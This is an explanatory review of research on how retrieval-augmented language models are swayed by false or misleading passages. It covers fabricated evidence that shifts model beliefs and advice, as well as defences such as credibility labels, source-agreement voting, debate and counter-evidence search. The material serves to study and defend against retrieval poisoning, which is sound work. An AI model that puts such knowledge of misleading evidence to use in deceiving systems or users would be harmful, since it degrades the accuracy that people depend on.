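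The paper's claim that larger models can be less robust is also weaker than it appears. After reading the evidence, Qwen2.5 72B believed the false claims slightly more than the 32B model did, but it had also believed them more beforehand, and on the hard claims its score rose by less (1.29 points, compared with 1.79). The result for reasoning is clearer. With reasoning turned on, Qwen-turbo started out slightly more skeptical but ended up with belief scores 23.1% higher than without it. Reasoning carefully from invented facts will often lead a model to the false claim they support.

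The evidence affected advice as well as ratings. Wan and colleagues asked models 800 practical questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, and compared their advice before and after adding false evidence. GPT-5 changed 29% of its recommendations and Qwen2.5 72B changed 37.6%, often replacing cautious advice with riskier suggestions.

Some of this is reasonable. Human experts found the evidence credible in 89.5% of cases, and a reader who cannot check a claim should normally believe it more after seeing credible support. The main experiments did not include true claims with honest evidence, so they do not show whether models would have believed those more. They do show that good writing and internal consistency are weak signs of truth, because someone who wants to deceive can supply both.

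### Asking what a text is trying to do

Wan and colleagues propose examining a text's purpose instead of its facts. A separate model reads the text and describes how the text might be designed to mislead, for example by quoting selectively. The main model then reads this description, followed by the text itself. The table shows the results for the hard claims after three rounds of revision.

| Model rating the claim | No description | Written by GPT-4.1 | Written by GPT-5 | Written by Qwen2.5 72B |
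|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

Belief fell in every case but stayed above its level for the claim alone. Descriptions by GPT-4.1 worked best, lowering scores by an average of 31.8% across all difficulties, but GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, an advantage a real system would rarely have. Descriptions by Qwen2.5 72B lowered scores by an average of 11.0%.

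The more serious doubt is whether the method can tell deceptive evidence from honest evidence. To show that intent is detectable, Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether each piece of evidence supported or opposed its claim, and it classed about 99% as supporting. But honest evidence for a true claim also supports that claim. A model that has to describe how a text might mislead will probably find something to say about any text, and its description could make the main model distrust true passages as well. The main tests of the method used only false claims, so it may have lowered belief in every claim, true or false, as a warning attached to every passage might. Testing it on true claims with genuine evidence would show whether it does.

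### Real web pages about health

Tests with invented evidence don't show how models handle what people actually publish. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) uses real web pages about 81 health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss. It has 920 pairs of pages, each with one page that agrees with the scientific evidence and one that contradicts it. The pages average more than 2,300 words. In the coffee example, the correct page reads like product advice for green coffee and the incorrect one mocks the idea, so tone wouldn't help in choosing between them.

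Zhang and colleagues looked most closely at Llama 3.1 8B and at Meditron3-8B, a version of it with further medical training. They measured two kinds of failure: keeping a wrong answer after reading a correct page, and giving up a right answer after reading an incorrect page.

| Model | Kept a wrong answer despite a correct page | Gave up a right answer after an incorrect page |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% | 58.7% |
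| Meditron3-8B | 38.3% | 31.9% |

Meditron3, the medical model, did much better on both measures. A model that had only become more or less likely to follow the pages would have improved on one and got worse on the other, so Meditron3's revisions followed the quality of the pages more closely. Its probabilities also moved in the right direction, rising after correct pages and falling after incorrect ones, while Llama's stayed close to certainty regardless of the page.

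Zhang and colleagues conclude that models fail more often by relying too much on their own knowledge than by believing a misleading page. This holds for the rates but not for the number of errors, because the two rates are shares of different groups. Without a page, Meditron3 was right in about 758 of the 920 cases and wrong in about 162. It therefore kept a wrong answer in about 62 of those 162 cases but gave up a right one in more than 200 of the 758. Which failure matters more in practice depends on how often the search returns incorrect pages.

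The prompts also told the models to answer from the page, so some of the models that seemed misled were following that instruction. Because 73.5% of the correct answers were "no", a model could reach that score by always answering "no". Llama got 77.9% right with no page and only 70.0% with a correct one, so even a correct page could lower its accuracy.

Content can help when a model has two pages to compare. GPT-4o scored 77.5% with no page, 97.5% with a correct page and 64.5% with an incorrect one. Given both, it scored 94.5% when the correct page came first and 81.1% when it came second. Both scores are higher than its score with no page, so something in the pages must have helped it choose between them. But the order of the pages alone still made a difference of more than 13 points.

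## What this means for systems that ground answers in retrieval

The operator of a RAG system mainly wants to know how many more answers would be right if the model distrusted some of its passages. As a rough, invented example, suppose a system finds a correct passage for 80 of 100 questions and a wrong one for the other 20. A model that follows every passage gets 80 right. With no passages, it would get 40% of each group right.

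A warning then makes the model ignore half of its passages, regardless of quality. It still follows 40 correct passages, which give 40 right answers, and 10 wrong ones, which give none. It answers the other 50 questions from stored knowledge and gets 20 right. The total is 60 right answers, 20 fewer than without the warning.

A more discerning model drops 8 of the 80 correct passages (10%) and 14 of the 20 wrong ones (70%). It answers 72 questions correctly by following the remaining correct passages. It also gets 40% of the 22 questions whose passages it dropped right, or 8.8 on average, for a total of 80.8. Although it is seven times as likely to drop a wrong passage as a correct one, it gains less than one correct answer per hundred questions over following every passage.

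The gain is small because the fallback is poor. Dropping a wrong passage gains only 0.4 of an answer on average, while dropping a correct one loses 0.6. If *c* is the model's closed-book accuracy, then:

change in right answers = *c* × (wrong passages dropped) − (1 − *c*) × (correct passages dropped)

Here that is 0.4 × 14 − 0.6 × 8 = 0.8. Dropping passages helps only if the share of dropped passages that are wrong exceeds 1 − *c*. In the example, 64% of the dropped passages were wrong, just above the 60% needed. The table gives the number of right answers for other levels of closed-book accuracy.

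| Closed-book accuracy | Drops half of all passages | Drops 10% of correct, 70% of wrong | Drops only the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 74.2 | 82 |
| 40% | 60 | 80.8 | 88 |
| 70% | 75 | 87.4 | 94 |

Even if a model judges the reliability of passages fairly well, accuracy improves little unless the model can also answer well without them. On recent news, where GPT-4o got about 9% of answers right without a passage, the same judgment would lower accuracy.

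A model could also decline to answer the 22 questions. It would then give 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, instead of 80 and 20, avoiding 14 errors but losing 8 right answers. Declining is better wherever a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

### Learning when to revise

*Return or Revise?*, from September 2026, measures a similar trade-off on real searches. Llama 3.1 8B first drafts an answer without documents. A search then finds five Wikipedia passages, and a second, specially trained model decides whether to return the draft or let Llama revise it using the passages.

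A simple approach would be to revise whenever the draft is probably wrong. But if the passages are no help, revising a wrong draft achieves nothing. The researchers therefore trained the second model to predict the effect of the revision itself. They graded both answers to every question, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and subtracted the draft's grade from the revision's. The result is +1 for a repair, −1 for a harm and 0 if nothing changed. The expected value, which they call recoverability, is:

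recoverability = P(repair) − P(harm)

Suppose a revision has a 5% chance of repairing a draft and a 10% chance of harming it. Its recoverability is −0.05, so the system should return the draft unrevised even if it is probably wrong.

For training, the researchers generated both a draft and a revised answer to each of 134,847 questions, so they knew the effect of every revision. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to read the question, draft and passages and estimate the probabilities of a repair, a harm and no change. They used separate questions to set the threshold for revising, then tested the system on another 25,870. Over half of these came from PopQA, which they had left out of the training data. The table shows accuracy with three search methods.

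| Search method | Keep every draft | Revise every draft | Learned choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 47.4% | 53.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| Word matching (BM25) | 47.4% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| BM25 with reranking | 47.4% | 57.8% | 58.8% | 60.8% |

Learning whether to keep or revise each draft raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points over revising every draft. The learned choice allowed at least 94% of the revisions that corrected a wrong answer, but also 38% to 46% of those that made a right answer wrong. Even a perfect choice could have gained only about 3 points, because revising every draft turned only about 3% of all answers from right to wrong.

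A matching model trained to predict only whether the draft was correct gained 0.6 to 1.1 points over revising every draft. Predicting the effect of the revision added only another 0.2 to 0.7 points, and the difference was statistically significant only for vector search. Asking Llama whether its own draft was true gained less than 0.1 point. The trained model did use the passages, however, since its gain fell to about 0.2 points when it was retrained with the passages hidden or with passages for a different question.

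Revision did more harm when the retrieved passages lacked a known correct answer. When the researchers revised every draft, 16.5% to 21.1% of the correct drafts became wrong if no passage contained such an answer, compared with 2.2% to 2.7% if at least three did. The 21.1% rate came after reranking. Reranking left fewer correct drafts without a passage containing a correct answer (1,992, compared with 3,309 for BM25 alone), but Llama was more likely to change those drafts to wrong answers. A reranker favors passages that match the question closely, and these may mislead a model more than passages that are plainly off topic. A live system can't use this finding directly, because it would need to know the correct answer to check whether the passages contain it.

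Llama sometimes replaced a correct draft answer with a wrong one even when the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. Asked for the second wife of Henry VIII, it correctly answered Anne Boleyn. The top passage also called Anne Boleyn his second wife, but it mentioned Anne of Cleves later, and Llama changed its answer to Anne of Cleves. The trained model correctly selected the draft.

The researchers replaced the revision with a fresh answer that Llama wrote from the passages without seeing its draft, as in ordinary RAG. The fresh answers were less accurate than the revisions, at 49.1% to 55.9%. But choosing between the draft and the fresh answer gave an accuracy of 57.1% to 61.1%, about 2 points higher than choosing between the draft and the revision. The fresh answers were right more often than the revisions on questions that the draft got wrong. With another model, OLMo 3 7B,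 using the fresh answer instead of the revision as the alternative to the draft added at least 4 points.

For the operator of an ordinary RAG system, the relevant baseline is always using the fresh answer. For Llama, choosing between the closed-book and passage-based answers beat that baseline by 5 to 8 points, a much larger gain than came from deciding when to revise. The opening example suggests this is because Llama had a good fallback. Its closed-book accuracy was 47.4%, almost as high as its accuracy with ordinary RAG. These results favor keeping the two answers separate until the system has to choose between them.

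The gains may be smaller for stronger models. The largest model tested, GPT-OSS-20B, rarely spoiled its correct drafts, and the learned choice improved its score by only 0.1 to 0.2 points over revising every draft. All the passages came from Wikipedia, so the main danger was passages about the wrong thing rather than deliberately false ones. The scoring also gives equal weight to fixing a wrong answer and spoiling a right one, which would be inappropriate for a system where spoiling a right answer is especially harmful.

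### A better source to fall back on

A model that discounts its only passage has to answer from memory. With several passages, it could use a better one instead if it can tell which is better. Skeptical prompts don't indicate which passage is better, and asking a model to rate its sources first works only if it already has some information about them. Two other methods get this information from outside the model, one from labels and the other from agreement between sources.

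Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models to use labels that rate each passage's credibility as high, medium or low, a method they call credibility-aware generation. To build the training data, they labeled passages by how well each matched a question, then had GPT-3.5 write an explanation that considered the labeled passages and reached the known answer. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to write such explanations.

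For testing, the label could also reflect a passage's age and source. If high, medium and low count as 3, 2 and 1, *R* is the passage's relevance and *S* is the reliability of its source, the formula is:

credibility = min(max(*R* − ⌊age / time limit⌋, 1), *S*)

The half-brackets mean rounding down. For example, suppose news on a subject stays current for three months, and a highly relevant article from a reliable source is seven months old. The article's relevance score falls from 3 to 1, so it is labelled low credibility. A passage could also get this label because it is off topic or comes from a poor source, so the label mixes relevance and reliability.

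Pan and colleagues ran a test with 480 news quiz questions, each with four possible answers. They collected a real article for each question and had language models write fake articles supporting wrong answers. The table shows accuracy when three-quarters of the articles were fake.

| Base model | No labels | Labels in the prompt | Trained to use labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
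| Llama 2 13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |

Without training, all three models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, except Mistral when it had labels. Training more than doubled the Llama models' scores, but not all of the gain came from learning to use labels. Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 7B on similar data without labels or explanations. When they gave this copy labels in the news test, it scored 38.3% in one of their tables and 42.7% in another. Training on credibility therefore added between 1.5 and 6 points to that model's score.

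The method depends on accurate labels. In the news test, Pan and colleagues knew which articles were fake because they had generated them. On three sets of general questions, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.6% when the labels came from the search system's relevance scores, and 61.0% when they were based on which passages supported the answer. A model trained to follow labels would presumably follow a high label on a false passage.

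Discarding every passage with a low label is simpler, but it makes labeling mistakes harder to recover from. ChatGPT scored 29% on the news test after Pan and colleagues discarded these passages, compared with 41% when it saw every passage with its label. Some of the real articles probably had low labels too, because discarding only fake ones should have made the questions easy.

To avoid the need for labels, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability from how often sources agree. Their method, RA-RAG, which they revised in 2025, works as follows:

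1. A language model answers a set of test questions from each source separately. If the source's documents don't support the answer, the system replaces it with "I don't know".
2. All sources start with equal weight, and a weighted vote selects a provisional answer to each question.
3. The system calculates how often each source matches the provisional answers, adjusts its weight, and votes again. It repeats this until the weights settle.
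4. When a user asks a question, the system goes through the sources from most to least reliable until it has found four with relevant documents. A weighted vote among these gives the final answer.

If a source matches the provisional answers a share *w* of the time and there are *N* sources, its weight is:

weight = *N* × *w* − 1

*N* is also the largest number of different answers the sources could give. A source that chose among *N* answers at random would match 1/*N* of the time and have a weight of 0. A source that matched less often would have a negative weight, which would count against the answer it gave.

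In one example, a user asks when the television series *Shameless* came back for season 8. Two of six sources give November 2018, one gives November 2017 and the other three give no answer. A majority vote would choose 2018, which is wrong. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two sources that give 2018 at 0.26 and 0.32, and that of the source that gives 2017 at 0.89. It selects 2017 because these estimates translate to a weight of about 4.3 for 2017 and a combined weight of about 1.5 for 2018.

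Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG mainly on simulated sources, which were right 60% of the time on average. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, RA-RAG answered 59.7% of questions correctly with 5 sources, 72.7% with 10 and 76.8% with 1,000. With more sources, it was more likely to find a reliable one with relevant information, a fallback that a single passage doesn't offer. It stopped at four relevant sources, so it needed fewer than nine model calls per question even with 1,000 sources. When more than four of nine sources were mostly false, simple majority voting did much worse, while RA-RAG still performed well.

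They also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X by checking their claims against Google News.

| Source | Claims | Actual share true | Estimated share true | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% |
| X account | 244 | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% |

The estimates are close, though the politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and the news search may have returned articles that already reported the verdicts. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is harder to apply to specialized subjects with few sources to compare. It would also be slow to detect that someone had hacked a previously reliable account.

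RA-RAG's most serious weakness is that it treats agreement as evidence of truth. Suppose three of five websites copy the same false claims and the other two are right. The three outvote the two, so the provisional answers are false. The copying sites match those answers every time and get a weight of 5 × 1 − 1 = 4, while the correct sites never match and get −1. Further rounds of voting repeat the mistake. Fine-tuning a model to discount repeated text, as in the experiment with tables, might not help, because here the copies come from different sources.

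### Testing the claim itself

An unsigned memo has no source record, and other documents may not mention its subject. A system can still test the memo's claim by arguing about it or looking for evidence against it.

Zhou and colleagues set up a debate about the retrieved passage using three copies of a model. The defender reads the passage and argues for the passage's answer. The critic sees only the question, defends the model's closed-book answer (the one it gives without the passage) and argues that the passage is misleading. A judge reads the exchange and decides whether the passage is reasonable. If it is, the system gives the passage's answer. If it isn't, the system gives the closed-book answer when the model's confidence in that answer is at least 0.90, and otherwise declines to respond.

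They tested this on 600 questions from *ClashEval*, half with a correct passage and half with a false one. The table compares it with an ordinary prompt with four worked examples.

| Model | Correct passage: ordinary prompt | Correct passage: debate | False passage: ordinary prompt | False passage: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.3% | 95.7% | 9.0% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 94.7% | 42.3% | 54.5% |
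| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 99.7% | 95.3% | 16.3% | 49.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 43.0% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.7% | 95.0% | 9.7% | 28.4% |

Debate helped every model with false passages and hurt every model with correct ones, so its net effect depends on how many passages are false. GPT-4o gained 12.2 points on false passages and lost 4.7 on correct ones, so debate would raise its accuracy only if more than about 28% of passages were false. The threshold is about 11% for Haiku and 61% for Sonnet. Zhou and colleagues describe their method as consistently better, but on Sonnet it scored 69.8% overall, compared with 72.7% for a simpler debate in which three copies of the model compare their answers.

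The scores for false passages may be slightly too high. Each size of error had 60 questions, but some of the percentages don't match a whole number out of 60. One GPT-4o score, 47.46%, fits 28 out of 59, so the scores seem to leave out some questions, perhaps those the system declined. Counting the missing questions as failures would lower GPT-4o's score to about 53% and Haiku's to about 47%.

Longer debates did not necessarily produce better judgments. In another version, where the judge picked the winning answer, GPT-4o scored 70.0% with correct passages and 57.3% with false ones after one round. After five rounds, its score rose to 96.0% with correct passages but fell to 45.3% with false ones. The judge had become more willing to accept both correct and false passages.

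The debate helps little with questions the model can't answer itself, as with any check against stored knowledge. If the retrieved passage for such a question is false, the best the system can do is decline to answer.

Searching for counter-evidence could help with such questions. *FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025) proposes a method in which GPT-4o drafts an answer from ordinary search results, then writes new queries to find evidence against it. A smaller model estimates the probability that each new passage contradicts the draft. If the estimate for any passage is at least 0.5, GPT-4o rewrites the answer using both sets of passages. For example, one draft recommended defibrillation for a patient whose heart had flatlined, a common television myth. The second search found medical guidelines that recommend CPR instead, and the system corrected the answer.

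Ravishankara tested FVA-RAG on 817 questions about common misconceptions. It answered about 80% correctly, compared with 71% to 74% for versions of two earlier methods, Self-RAG and CRAG, that Ravishankara recreated by prompting GPT-4o. In one comparison, FVA-RAG was right on 124 questions that Self-RAG got wrong, but wrong on 60 that Self-RAG got right.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the counter-evidence. Ravishankara does not report the accuracy of the unrevised drafts, which would show how many answers the rewriting repaired or harmed. When he repeated the test with a document collection that contained more counter-evidence, the system rewrote 239 answers instead of 200 but got only about two more questions right.

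FVA-RAG also checks whether a passage contradicts the draft, not whether the passage is true. This works well for common misconceptions, because the refutations are easy to find and usually correct. But a search for evidence against a true statement about vaccines would also find plenty. A single contradictory passage is enough to reopen an answer, so the chance of wrongly reopening one grows with the number of passages retrieved. If the second search returns three passages and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly appearing to contradict a true draft, the system would reopen about 27% of true drafts. *Return or Revise?* describes CounterRefine, a 2026 system that makes the search less one-sided by looking for evidence both for and against a draft before deciding whether to keep it.

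Operators can't rank these methods by their published scores, because the researchers used different questions and mostly older models. The choice depends more on what the operator knows. A company that tracks which of its documents are current can label them. Voting suits news searches that cover many outlets, provided the outlets did their own reporting. Debate makes sense for subjects on which the model already answers well without retrieval, and searching for counter-evidence makes sense where reliable refutations are easy to find.

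### Faithful answers and true answers

An answer is faithful if it follows from the passages the system supplied, and true if it is right about the world. Faithfulness is much easier to test because developers can check it without knowing the right answer, but an answer can have either property without the other.

*Return or Revise?* describes some errors as a faithful reading of the wrong passage. Asked who wrote the screenplay for *The Terminal*, Llama correctly named Sacha Gervasi in its draft, but changed its answer to William Wisher Jr. after the search returned passages about *The Terminator*. Asked when the Golden State Warriors won their first championship, Llama correctly answered 1947, but changed its answer to 2015 after the search returned pages about the teams of 2015 to 2018. A user who opened the cited page could notice that it was about a different film or period.

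A false passage on the right subject is harder to catch. GPT-4o took a wrong olanzapine dose from a *ClashEval* passage, and a user who checked the passage would have found the same figure there. When asked for a birthplace, GPT-4o correctly answered Simferopol even though the passage said "Simpsonsopolis". A test that only measures whether answers match the passage would accept the wrong dose and reject the correct birthplace.

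This is a problem for methods that correct answers by checking them against the retrieved passages. Ravishankara points out that an answer can pass such a check by agreeing with bad evidence. Faithfulness is still important in RA-RAG, which removes answers that a source's documents don't support, because otherwise it might count the model's mistake against the source. It then uses the other sources to estimate which answer is true.

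A citation shows users where a claim supposedly comes from, so they can check whether the page makes the claim, who published it and when. It does not show that the page is right, that other retrieved pages agreed with it, or that the model relied on it. The model may have drawn the answer from its training and then found a matching passage to cite.

In the opening example, a model that followed every passage could give 100 faithful answers with accurate citations, and 20 of them would be false. The more discerning model would have a supporting passage for 78 answers, of which 72 (92%) would be true. It would answer the other 22 from memory, and only about 9 of those (40%) would be true. The system should mark the answers that came from memory so that users can tell the two groups apart, and it should not link to a passage the model had rejected.
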